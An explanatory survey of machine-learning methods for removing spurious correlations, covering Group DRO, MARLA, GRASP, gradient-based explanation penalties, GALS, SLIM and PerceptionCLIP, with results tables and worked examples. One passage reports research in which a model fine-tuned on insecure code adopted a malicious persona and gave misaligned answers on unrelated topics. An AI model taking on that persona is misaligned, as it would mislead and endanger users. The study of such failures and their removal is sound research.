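These methods date from 2019 to 2022, and the scores that made them well known are from before 2025. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared many of them in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* and reran several without any group labels. The table below shows worst-group accuracies. The Group DRO figures come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the rest come from Gourabathina and colleagues, who took the first Just Train Twice result from the 2021 paper.

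| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | ERM on Waterbirds | CelebA | ERM on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training and validation examples | 91.4% | 63.7% | 88.9% | 47.8% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation examples | 86.7% | 69.1% | 81.1% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 71.2% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 57.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | None | 89.0% | 69.1% | 73.7% | 57.6% |

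The two sets of scores for ordinary training (ERM) differ by 5 to 10 points, so small differences between rows mean little, but the drop for Just Train Twice is too large to dismiss. Without group labels for choosing its settings, it barely beat ordinary training on Waterbirds and did worse than it on CelebA. The last-layer result probably understates how well that method works, because the rerun had no group labels to balance the data with.

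IRM is older than Waterbirds, so its original paper doesn't report a Waterbirds score. Gourabathina and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays. They gave each method labels for the patients' race but measured accuracy for every combination of race and gender. IRM's worst-group accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 69.6% for Group DRO and 41.7% for ordinary training. These runs varied by about seven points, so IRM and Group DRO were effectively tied.

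### Two results in favor of ordinary training

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who had proposed IRM, published *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Domain generalization means training a model on data from several environments so that it does well in a new one. Researchers had claimed that many methods beat ordinary training at this, but they had tested them with different datasets, networks and amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the methods under the same conditions and found that none convincingly beat well-tuned ERM.

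This counts against IRM and similar methods, but it doesn't contradict the table. Group DRO had labels that identified the shortcut in every training image, and its developers chose settings using validation images from all four groups. A domain generalization method is given only the environment each example came from, and its developers have to choose settings without data from the new environment. The drop for Just Train Twice without group labels has a similar cause, since its developers could no longer tell which settings helped the rare groups.

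The other result came from Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained an image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and then tested it on birds with a plain gray background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual images and 93.7% on the gray ones. They repeated this with training data in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on the usual images but was still 94% on gray backgrounds. A model trained only on gray backgrounds got 95.5% on the same gray test. The networks had evidently learned to recognize the birds almost as well as if there had been no shortcut, but on the usual images the background could outweigh the bird in their predictions.

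The results with gray images also count against the simplest kind of removal, erasing the shortcut from the training data. The model trained only on gray backgrounds had 75.2% accuracy in the worst group of the usual images, hardly better than the model trained on the usual images. Its training data contained no other backgrounds, so it had not learned to ignore them. A model trained on birds whose backgrounds matched the label half the time got 91.9%.

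Kirichenko and colleagues also used images that pair a simple digit with a more complicated picture, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments. When the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of the training examples, a new last layer could recover the complicated feature almost as accurately as a network trained without the digit. When the digit predicted the label in every training example, the network had 0% accuracy in its worst group. The new layer still recovered the complicated feature if the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck.

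If the core feature is already in the network, removing the shortcut looks much easier, since a developer may need to refit only one layer. But the Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, where it probably learned a good deal about birds, although the results with digits did not depend on such pretraining. A network can also discard important attributes before its last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They let the new classifier choose features from all layers and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

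### Removal methods from 2026

Recent methods try to remove the shortcut with less knowledge of it. Gourabathina and colleagues start from Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that the core feature is often already present. They train a model in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data and use the other 20% to correct its last step. They weight each example in this 20% in proportion to *e* raised to the power *γ*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label and *γ* controls how much the difficult examples count. With *γ* = 3, an example with *p* = 0.1 counts 11 times as much as one with *p* = 0.9.

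The method, called MARLA, then finds the few directions along which the features of these weighted examples vary most. It learns a correction to the model's scores that can use only those directions:

new scores = old scores + *A*ᵀ*V*ᵀ*z*,

where *z* is the list of features, the columns of *V* are the chosen directions, and *A* is the only part that training changes. The restriction matters. When Gourabathina and colleagues retrained the whole last layer instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.0%, compared with 90.1% for MARLA.

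With no group labels, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA, without lowering average accuracy on either. It had the highest worst-group score on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the highest on the other two. This is strong evidence that a developer can sometimes correct for a shortcut without labeling it. Labels still helped on CelebA, where the best method with validation group labels reached 89.4%.

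Results on chest X-rays were more mixed. Worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. MARLA also depends on the model having low confidence in the right answer where it fails, and on those failures having something in common. It can't supply a core feature that the network never learned, and it may treat mislabeled examples as difficult ones.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) concerns spurious correlations that language models learn during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as those about ethics or personal advice. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute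 this to a spurious correlation. The training examples came from instructions to write as a malicious programmer who hides security flaws, so the task always appeared with a malicious persona, and the model learned both.

Their method, GRASP, does not need to know what the persona is. It first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and examines how the weights changed. The persona is the same in every example, so it should push the weights in the same direction each time. The task involves many different security flaws, which should push them in many directions. GRASP therefore takes the largest single direction of change in each weight matrix, which two lists of numbers *u* and *v* describe, to be the persona. It then discards this model and fine-tunes the original again, removing that direction from every gradient *g*:

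*g* ← *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩*uv*ᵀ.

The term ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ measures how much of the gradient lies along the direction. If a gradient has 3 units along the direction and 4 at right angles to it, removing the part along the direction leaves only the 4. This doesn't erase anything the original model had already learned along that direction.

In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning made 59.1% of answers to general questions misaligned, or 4.0% when the researchers excluded incoherent answers. With GRASP, both figures were 0%. The model still wrote vulnerable code, which was the task, in 92.3% of tests, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The best earlier method they list, which had labels for the persona, left 0.5% of coherent answers misaligned and reduced task performance to 84.8%.

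GRASP was less successful in a test with less artificial data. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small chat model on financial advice from Reddit, choosing posts so that 70% leaned to the political right. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 33.6% to 47.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 39.7% with GRASP. An AI judge rated the substance of the model's financial advice on a scale from 0 to 5. The original model scored 1.69, compared with 0.99 after fine-tuning with GRASP and 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning, so both fine-tuned versions gave worse advice than the original.

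GRASP's guarantee depends on the shortcut producing a stronger and more uniform push than the task. If the task is simple, it could produce the largest direction of change itself, and GRASP would then remove what the developer wanted the model to learn. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it.

Other recent methods need more information about the shortcut. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) concerns models that answer questions about images and sometimes report an object because its usual surroundings are present. In the most successful version, a language model suggests surroundings that often accompany an object, and a detector finds them in images. Further training then makes the vision-language model less likely to answer "yes" when the surroundings appear without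 the object, while preserving that answer when the object appears without them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for one model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, and by 12 to 17 points for two newer ones. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning was small for CLIP on Waterbirds (79.6% versus 77.1%).

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) edit the network's weights directly. They take an image with the shortcut and a copy without it, find the layer most responsible for the difference in the model's output, and change that layer so that it responds the same way to both. They tested this on photographs of skin lesions in which colored patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Using ten cleaned images, they cut the difference in accuracy between images with and without patches from 26 percentage points to 1.5. To make the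 cleaned images, someone first had to notice the patches and then paint over them with skin from elsewhere in the photograph.

### Unknown groups and lost information

The main practical weakness of removal is that developers must first identify the shortcut. Gourabathina and colleagues prove a limited version of this objection for Group DRO. They show that any division of the data into groups includes at least one group for which one of two things is true when it is left out. Either ordinary training already does as well as possible on the remaining groups, or some model that is optimal for those groups does worse than ordinary training on the omitted one. The proof does not show that leaving out a group always causes harm. But developers can't label groups that don't exist yet, and the groups that matter can change, as they did when new variants, vaccines and treatments appeared during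 the COVID-19 pandemic.

Trying to remove a shortcut can also do harm when the model barely relies on one. On records of patients with acute heart conditions, ordinary training scored 93.3% on its worst group, while Just Train Twice, run without group labels, scored 67.2%. Methods like Just Train Twice give more weight to examples the model gets wrong, on the assumption that these errors reveal a shortcut, but the examples may instead be ambiguous or mislabeled.

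Sagawa and colleagues reply that people can often name the relevant groups in advance, using examples such as differences between laboratory batches, patient demographics and artifacts in medical images. They report additional experiments in which Group DRO maintained high worst-group accuracy with imperfectly specified groups. Their reply is reasonable for a hospital that already suspects a particular artifact. It is less convincing for the chest drains described earlier, which were noticed only after a radiologist reviewed a finished model's errors. MARLA is a better answer for such cases, provided that the model has low confidence where it fails.

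The other objection is that removal can discard information that is useful in some conditions. Correcting Yang and colleagues' skin-lesion model lowered its accuracy on images with patches from 87.5% to 62.5% and hardly changed its accuracy on images without them (61.5% before, 61.0% after). Supporters of removal can fairly say that the lost 25 percentage points never reflected any ability to recognize a lesion. But a clinic where patches still appeared only beside benign lesions would get more wrong answers from the corrected model.

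Gilligan-Lee and colleagues accept part of this objection. They argue that developers should remove the correlation but keep the feature, because it may be useful to the original model. They compared GRASP with a method that deletes the same direction from the model's internal activity whenever it answers. Both reduced misalignment in a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice to about 0.5% or less. But deletion halved the model's score on the medical task and made it refuse 65 of 800 general questions, while GRASP left the score unchanged and led to 10 refusals.

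In the unlearning study, removing the shortcut changed 464 of LLaVA's wrong answers to right ones and 18 right answers to wrong ones, out of 2,400 questions designed to expose spurious correlations. The exact counts are uncertain because the paper gives two different accuracies for the corrected model on this benchmark, 78.3% and 71.9%. The questions also favor removal, since they are meant to catch models that rely on an object's surroundings. Most of the newly wrong answers involved objects that were small, distant, partly hidden or ambiguous, where the surroundings may have been the best evidence available.

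## The view that the model should be shown which evidence counts

Removal methods work best when someone can name the shortcut or when the training data contain exceptions that reveal it. Other researchers start by specifying the evidence the model should use. A label gives the right answer for an example but not the reason for it, so several rules can fit a dataset with a shortcut equally well. A rationale marks the relevant evidence, which can eliminate some of those rules.

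This argument is strongest when the shortcut has no exceptions. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, sorting the images by bird or by background would produce the same labels. Two of Group DRO's four groups would be empty, and Just Train Twice would have no exceptions to give extra weight. But the developer still knows that the task is about birds, and can tell the model this without knowing that the backgrounds are misleading.

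Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested the idea on images of 5 × 5 pixels. In one class, the four corners were all the same color and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colors. In the other class, neither was true. A network could have used either rule, but it learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 when every training batch included some of them.

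Marking could also reduce the amount of data the network needed. When everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without any marks. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until the dataset was large enough. The remaining rule was probably harder to learn, and the marks did not make it easier.

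### The explanation penalty

Ross and colleagues add a penalty to ordinary training. It depends on the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output changes when one input value changes slightly. They minimize the sum of three terms:

−Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + *λ*₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ².

The first term is the usual error, where *y*ₙₖ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class. The second term penalizes sensitivity only to pixels marked as irrelevant, where *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if someone marked pixel *j* of example *n* and 0 otherwise. The third term is the ordinary small penalty on large weights.

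Take images with only four pixels, two showing the bird and two showing the background. Each pixel is +1 if it looks like a waterbird or water, and −1 if it looks like a landbird or land. All four agree in every training image. A simple model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results to get a score *s*, and gives "waterbird" the probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). Compare two sets of weights:

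background model: 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8

bird model: 1, 1, 0, 0

For a waterbird on water, both models have a score of 2, a "waterbird" probability of 88.1% and an error of −ln 0.881 = 0.127, so the training labels give no reason to prefer either. For a waterbird on land, with pixels 1, 1, −1, −1, the background model's score is −1.2, so it gives "waterbird" a probability of 23% and gets the answer wrong. The bird model's probability is still 88.1%.

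The two background pixels are now marked as irrelevant. In this model, the gradient inside the penalty is *w*ⱼ(1 − 2*p*), where *w*ⱼ is the pixel's weight. For each background pixel, the background model has a gradient of 0.8 × (1 − 1.762) = −0.609. The squares of these two gradients add up to 0.742. With *λ*₁ = 1 and the small third term left out, the background model's loss on this image rises from 0.127 to 0.869. The bird model's loss stays at 0.127, so training now favors the bird model.

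The penalty discourages sensitivity to irrelevant pixels but does not reward sensitivity to relevant ones. Ross and colleagues designed it this way because, when a model is already confident, small changes in the relevant pixels should often change its output very little, and nobody knows in advance how large the change should be.

A developer must also choose *λ*₁, and validation accuracy is a poor guide if the validation images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their test, missing this target by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger penalty lowered the model's accuracy to chance. This rule doesn't require group labels, unlike the usual way of choosing settings for Just Train Twice.

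The main image test used MNIST digits with a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square corresponded to the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Ordinary training produced 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the squares marked, the network reached 96%, the same as its accuracy on digits without squares. A second test used records of breast tumors with four unrelated measurements of iris flowers attached. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. A network trained with those measurements marked did almost equally well with and without them.

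The marks took no extra work in these tests because the researchers had added the shortcuts themselves. On real photographs, someone would have to outline the bird in each image. A gradient penalty also may not be the best way to use those outlines. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that its method of training on given reasons outperformed both gradient regularization and training without reasons on all three of its datasets with spurious features.

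### Finding the evidence from a sentence

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, replaced the marks on each image with a description of the whole task. Their method, GALS, gives CLIP the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". For each training image, it calculates a saliency map of the regions that most affect how well the image matches each phrase. The average of the two maps gives every pixel *j* a relevance *M*ⱼ between 0 and 1. A separate image classifier then trains with the ordinary loss plus

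*λ* Σⱼ |(1 − *M*ⱼ) · ∂*y*/∂*x*ⱼ|,

averaged over the images, where *y* is the classifier's output. Sensitivity to a pixel with a relevance of 0.9 therefore counts at a tenth of its size, and sensitivity to one with a relevance of 0.1 counts at nine tenths. The finished classifier does not need CLIP.

Humans supplied two short phrases for all 4,795 Waterbirds training images. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 76.5%, compared with 73.1% for the same network with ordinary training. On a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions to the spurious correlation, worst-group accuracy rose from 34.3% to 56.7%. CLIP could help the classifier find the bird even though it was poor at telling waterbirds from landbirds, with a zero-shot accuracy of 43.5% on the worst group.

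The first gain is small compared with that of Group DRO, which reaches about 90%. The second is more impressive because Group DRO would have had no examples from the two missing groups. But Petryk and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on validation images with balanced backgrounds, and a developer facing an unknown shortcut might not have such images.

They then kept the training images and labels from the version without exceptions, but changed the phrases to ones such as "a photo of a landscape" and counted an answer as correct if it matched the background. Worst-group accuracy on this task was 80.2%, compared with 72.9% for ordinary training. This is the best direct evidence for the claim that labels leave the choice of rule open, because the same labels could teach either task and the phrases influenced which one the network learned.

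GALS also improved accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2% on photographs of five cuts of red meat, where the training set contained wrong labels and cluttered plates. Results were mixed on photographs of people, which the researchers labeled by the gender mentioned in the captions. The share of women classified correctly rose from 66.8% to 74.2%, but the share of men fell from 83.6% to 79.8%, and the network misclassified more men as women. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a greater tendency to predict "woman".

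### Asking people to judge the model's maps

Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, ask people to judge saliency maps instead of drawing outlines. They train a model in the ordinary way, calculate a saliency map for each training image, and group images in which the model relies on similar features. On Waterbirds, they used 120 groups and selected the most typical image from each. A person looks at the map for each selected image and answers yes or no to whether the model is focusing on the right thing.

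An algorithm extends these answers to similar images, and SLIM discards the images whose maps are probably wrong. In the remaining images, SLIM treats the highlighted regions as the core feature and everything else as background. It uses this division to select a small training set with varied birds against varied backgrounds. A new model then trains on that set in the ordinary way.

The 120 answers cover 2.5% of the Waterbirds training set. People took an average of 4.5 seconds per answer, or nine minutes for all 120. Recording the background in all 4,795 images, at 4.9 seconds each, would take about six and a half hours. SLIM raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.1% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 91.7%. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% in the same comparison. With only 60 answers, SLIM's worst-group accuracy was 78.2%, and using more than 120 answers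 made little difference.

On CelebA, 200 answers raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 89.4%, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO. On photographs of skin lesions with colored patches, 120 answers raised it from 56.7% to 79.1%, above Group DRO's 66.8%.

These results strongly support the claim that a few human judgments about evidence can replace thousands of group labels. They are less informative about the explanation penalty, because SLIM uses the judgments to balance the training data and does not penalize the new model's maps. Balancing the data is close to what the removal methods do.

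### Gaze and written explanations

For text, researchers can estimate which words matter from how long readers look at each one. Mathias, Kanojia and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Using Gaze Behaviour for Natural Language Processing*, note that recording gaze is expensive and slow. Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, instead simulated gaze with E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements during reading.

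Their method, which is unrelated to SLIM, measures how strongly each word is associated with a label in two ways. One measure weights each occurrence of the word by the network's attention to it, and the other by the simulated gaze. After scaling both scores to run from 0 to 1, the method calculates

shortcut score = (network score − gaze score) / network score.

A word with a network score of 0.8 and a gaze score of 0.2 has a shortcut score of 0.75. The method then trains a second network to match the first network's answers, after making those answers less confident for sentences that contain likely shortcuts. An additional loss pushes the second network's attention toward the simulated gaze.

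Ren and Xiong tested this with two language models, BERT-base and RoBERTa, on natural language inference, fact checking and recognizing paraphrases. They included test sets in which the usual clues fail, such as HANS, which is designed to detect models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence implies another. They report significantly better results on such tests without lower accuracy on ordinary ones.

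However, simulated gaze is an uncertain substitute for a rationale. *Improving Natural Language Processing Tasks with Human Gaze-Guided Neural Attention* (2020) trained models to predict where people look. The version trained only on simulated gaze from E-Z Reader was consistently the worst, although the simulated data helped when the researchers combined it with human recordings. Gaze also reflects how hard a word is to read as well as how much it matters. Readers may pass quickly over "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the method might then treat the word as a shortcut.

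Gaze is more informative when people read to answer the same question as the model. *Gaze-Guided Learning* (2025) describes GAZE4HATE, a dataset that combines gaze recordings with annotators' judgments about hate speech. Adding the time readers spent on each word significantly improved a model's predictions.

A written explanation can convey more information than gaze or a highlighted word. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-Based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, trained language models to write a justification along with each answer. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is playing an instrument". The target might be "contradiction" with the explanation "A guitar is an instrument, so somebody is playing one". A model can predict the label from the phrase "nobody is", but it needs the premise to write the explanation.

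Ludan and colleagues put artificial cues in the training data and tested the models on data without the cues. Models trained with explanations lost less accuracy than models trained on the answers alone. However, someone has to write a sentence of explanation for each training example, which takes much longer than giving a yes-or-no answer. The model could also learn to write good explanations without using them to reach the answer, and still choose the label from the cue.

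### Language guidance in 2026

In October 2026, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested two ways of using a language model to train an image classifier without marking any pixels. The explicit method needs one written description per class. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and training penalizes the classifier when the similarities between images differ from the similarities between their descriptions:

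(*λ*/*N*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (similarity of images *i* and *j* − similarity of their class descriptions)²,

where *N* is the number of images in the batch. The implicit method needs no descriptions. It passes the image features through a small pretrained language model, whose weights stay fixed, before the final classification.

Gowda and colleagues compared both with ordinary training of the same network, ResNet-18. One of their tests, Skewed-CelebA, reverses the usual CelebA task by making gender the label and hair color the shortcut. In the training images, most blond people are women and most of the others are men.

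| Dataset | Group | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Skewed-CelebA | Man, not blond | 94.7% | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Skewed-CelebA | Blond woman | 92.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
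| Skewed-CelebA | Blond man | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Skewed-CelebA | Woman, not blond | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |

Both methods improved accuracy on every group. On Skewed-CelebA, implicit guidance also narrowed the accuracy gap between blond women and other women from 64 percentage points to 43. On Waterbirds, however, the gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land grew slightly, from 64 points to 67. The network recognized waterbirds better overall, but its accuracy on them depended as much on the background as before, and it still misclassified four out of five waterbirds on land.

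The paper reports a relative gain of 66% for this group, but its results give 61%, or 7.6 percentage points. Accuracy started at 12.5%, far below the 62.6% and 73.1% that ordinary training reached with a larger network in the SLIM and GALS studies, so the final scores are not comparable across the three. On Skewed-CelebA, descriptions assigned to the wrong classes also produced some of the gain, so the meaning of the text can't account for all of it.

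Gowda and colleagues present their study as a comparison of two kinds of guidance, not as a new solution to shortcuts. It supports the modest conclusion that information from language can help a classifier trained on ordinary labels. On Waterbirds, that information was not enough to make the classifier ignore the background.

### Disagreement, overlap and misleading maps

Showing a model the right evidence requires people to agree on what it is. Xuan and colleagues recruited 60 people to identify the spurious feature in 120 Waterbirds images and another 60 to judge whether saliency maps were correct. On average, 81.9% of people gave the most common answer about the spurious feature, compared with 94.6% for the maps. On NICO, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings, the figures were 70.1% and 95.1%. Part of the difference on NICO arises because the question about the maps had only two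 possible answers, so at least 50% of people had to give the most common one, while the question about surroundings had more options.

This answers the worry about disagreement well, at least for objects as easy to recognize as birds. Specialists reading scans might agree less. Ross and colleagues also expected some marks to be wrong, so their method penalizes the use of marked pixels instead of deleting them. The model can still use strong evidence in a marked region.

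A harder problem is that GALS works only when the spurious pixels are separate from the relevant ones, as Petryk and colleagues acknowledge. It would not help a model that relies on race to estimate age, because both affect the same parts of the face. A chest drain presents a similar difficulty. The tube ends in the same space as the trapped air, so a radiologist who outlined the air might have to include part of the tube.

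A mask also can't indicate how a feature should affect the answer. Ross and colleagues describe a model of hospital readmission that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in patients with pneumonia. Patients with both conditions are at greater risk, but they had received better care. Marking asthma as irrelevant would remove the dangerous rule, but it would also remove a real warning sign. Ross and colleagues suggest that future versions could specify whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction.

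Language can distinguish between properties that share the same pixels. In Skewed-CelebA, the shape of someone's hair may be fair evidence of gender while its color is not, and no outline can separate the two. Explicit guidance reduced that dataset's gap between blond women and other women from 64 points to 48, although the control with mismatched descriptions makes it hard to say how much of the reduction came from the content of the descriptions.

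The remaining objection is that training can improve a map without changing the model's decisions. In the four-pixel example, halving all the background model's weights, to 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, halves every score but keeps its sign, so the model gives the same answer to every image. Its confidence on the training image falls from 88.1% to 73.1%, and its penalty falls from 0.742 to 0.068. The ordinary error rises, but the total loss still drops from 0.869 to 0.382. Someone looking only at the penalty would think the model had nearly stopped using the background.

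Measurements on real networks also show that maps focused more on the bird do not always come with better decisions. Petryk and colleagues measured how often the most influential point in an image fell on the bird. On Waterbirds without exceptions, this happened in 46.5% of images for the ordinary network and 26.3% for one that gave extra weight to the rarer class, yet their worst-group accuracies were almost the same, at 34.3% and 34.8%. In the SLIM comparison, Group DRO's maps overlapped less with the birds than SLIM's did, but its worst-group accuracy was slightly higher. In Gowda and colleagues' maps, the guided networks focus more on the bird, but the gap between waterbirds on water and on land did not shrink.

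Supporters can reply that the penalty is added to the ordinary loss, so training still favors better evidence. In the four-pixel example, the bird model's loss of 0.127 is still much lower than the 0.382 that the background model reaches by becoming less confident. GALS also changed more than the input gradients used in its penalty. Petryk and colleagues ran the bird test with a separate method that hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. The most influential point fell on the bird in 59.3% of images, up from 46.5%, and worst-group accuracy rose by 22 points. The accuracy gain is stronger evidence than the change in the most influential point, because it comes from images in which the bird and the background point to different answers.

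## The view that the image's setting should be described to the model

GALS uses phrases to direct a classifier to the bird in a photograph. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), originally titled "More Context, Less Distraction", proposes also describing the background to CLIP, in prompts such as "a photo of a landbird, on water". The method changes the text without changing the model.

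Describing the background may help a model that already relies on it too much. A photograph of a landbird on a lake contains the lake whether or not the prompt mentions it, and the phrase "a photo of a waterbird" partly matches the lake because most web pictures of waterbirds show water. If both class descriptions include "on water", both match the lake and differ only in the bird they name, so the bird should determine which description matches better. An and colleagues suspect that this explanation is correct but do not claim to have proved it.

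The idea comes from human vision. Someone who sees an upside-down photograph notices its orientation and allows for it when identifying the object. A more direct reason to expect the method to work is that CLIP was trained on web captions, which often mention color, style or background as well as the object. OpenAI has not released these captions, but a similar public collection includes "Men's Classics Round Bracelets Watch in Grey". A prompt that describes the setting resembles such captions more closely than the class name alone does.

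### How PerceptionCLIP works

The user lists contextual attributes and the values each can take. For Waterbirds, An and colleagues began with one attribute, background, and two values, "on land" and "on water". CLIP then scores the image *x* against a description of every pair of class *y* and value *z*. The score *s*(*y*, *z*) measures the similarity between CLIP's embeddings (lists of numbers) of the image and the description. If a value has several natural wordings, such as "upside-down" and "the photo is upside-down", the method averages their embeddings.

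The rest is arithmetic on these scores. PerceptionCLIP first estimates how likely each setting is:

*p*(*z* | *x*) = [Σ exp(*s*(*y*, *z*)/*τ*) over all *y*] / [Σ exp(*s*(*y*, *z*)/*τ*) over all *y* and *z*],

where exp(*a*) means *e* raised to the power *a*, and *τ* is a setting called the temperature. It then works out how likely each class would be in each setting:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) = exp(*s*(*y*, *z*)) / [Σ exp(*s*(*y*′, *z*)) over all classes *y*′].

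Finally, it weights the class probabilities by the probabilities of the settings and adds them up:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) × *p*(*z* | *x*), summing over *z*.

The method predicts the class with the highest total. It sums over every setting instead of choosing the most likely one because CLIP is often wrong about settings. An and colleagues altered half of the ImageNet test images in one of 13 ways, such as blurring them or turning them upside down, and had CLIP identify the altered ones. CLIP was right about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

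A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities of the settings closer together, which suits a user who does not fully trust CLIP's estimate. At a temperature of 1, the denominator of the second formula is the same as the numerator of the first. The two cancel when multiplied, and each class's total is proportional to

Σ exp(*s*(*y*, *z*)), summing over *z*.

The user can then skip estimating the setting and add up these numbers for each class. An and colleagues point out that this one-step version is close to prompt ensembling, an earlier technique that combines 80 templates such as "a bad photo of a dog" and "a sculpture of a dog". Many of those templates describe a contextual attribute, which may be why they help. With the two-step version, though, a person can see which setting CLIP inferred and correct for its mistakes.

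### A worked example

Suppose a photograph shows a landbird on water. CLIP's similarities range from −1 to 1. The scores below are invented, and each is a similarity multiplied by 100, as is usual before taking exponentials.

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Waterbird | 29 |
| Landbird | 28 |
| Landbird, on water | 31 |
| Waterbird, on water | 30 |
| Waterbird, on land | 27 |
| Landbird, on land | 26 |

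When the setting is not described, "waterbird" scores one point higher than "landbird". Each point multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72, so CLIP gives "waterbird" a probability of 73% and "landbird" 27%.

With the settings included and a temperature of 1, the two "on water" descriptions have much higher scores than the two "on land" ones, and the probability of water comes to 98.2%. If the setting is water, "landbird" wins by one point and has a probability of 73.1%. If the setting is land, it loses by one point and has a probability of 26.9%. The total for "landbird" is

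0.982 × 0.731 + 0.018 × 0.269 = 0.72,

so the method now gives the right answer. The one-step version gives the same total.

A temperature of 5 would lower the probability of water to 69% and the total for "landbird" to 59%. The answer would still be right but less confident, because the method would give more weight to the possibility that the bird is on land. The extra weight would be useful if CLIP had misclassified a wet field as a lake, but here it only weakens a correct inference.

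### Why the added words do not cancel out

The example assumes that adding "on water" to both descriptions helps one class more than the other, but it is not obvious why it would. The following argument, which does not come from An and colleagues, narrows down the possible explanations.

Suppose that text embeddings simply added up, so that the embedding of "landbird, on water" was the embedding of "landbird" plus the embedding of "on water". The scores would add up as well, and the difference between the classes would be

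[*s*(landbird) + *s*(on water)] − [*s*(waterbird) + *s*(on water)] = *s*(landbird) − *s*(waterbird).

The phrase "on water" cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With the scores above, the difference would be 28 − 29 = −1 in every setting, so "landbird" would have a probability of 27% on both water and land. Any weighted average of the two is also 27%, whatever the temperature. PerceptionCLIP would then give the same answer as ordinary zero-shot classification. Any change in the answer must come from an interaction between the words or from normalization, the step in which CLIP rescales every embedding to the same length.

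Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, give "green house" as an example of an interaction, because its meaning is not just the meaning of "green" plus the meaning of "house". They also prove a result that fits the cancellation argument. In a model like CLIP, the embeddings of combined phrases add up exactly if and only if the model treats the parts as independent given the image. For Waterbirds, this would mean that a description of the background gives the model no further information about the bird once it has the image. Trager and colleagues found that sums often approximate CLIP's embeddings of combined phrases well, so PerceptionCLIP may depend on the fairly small part of the embeddings that the sums miss.

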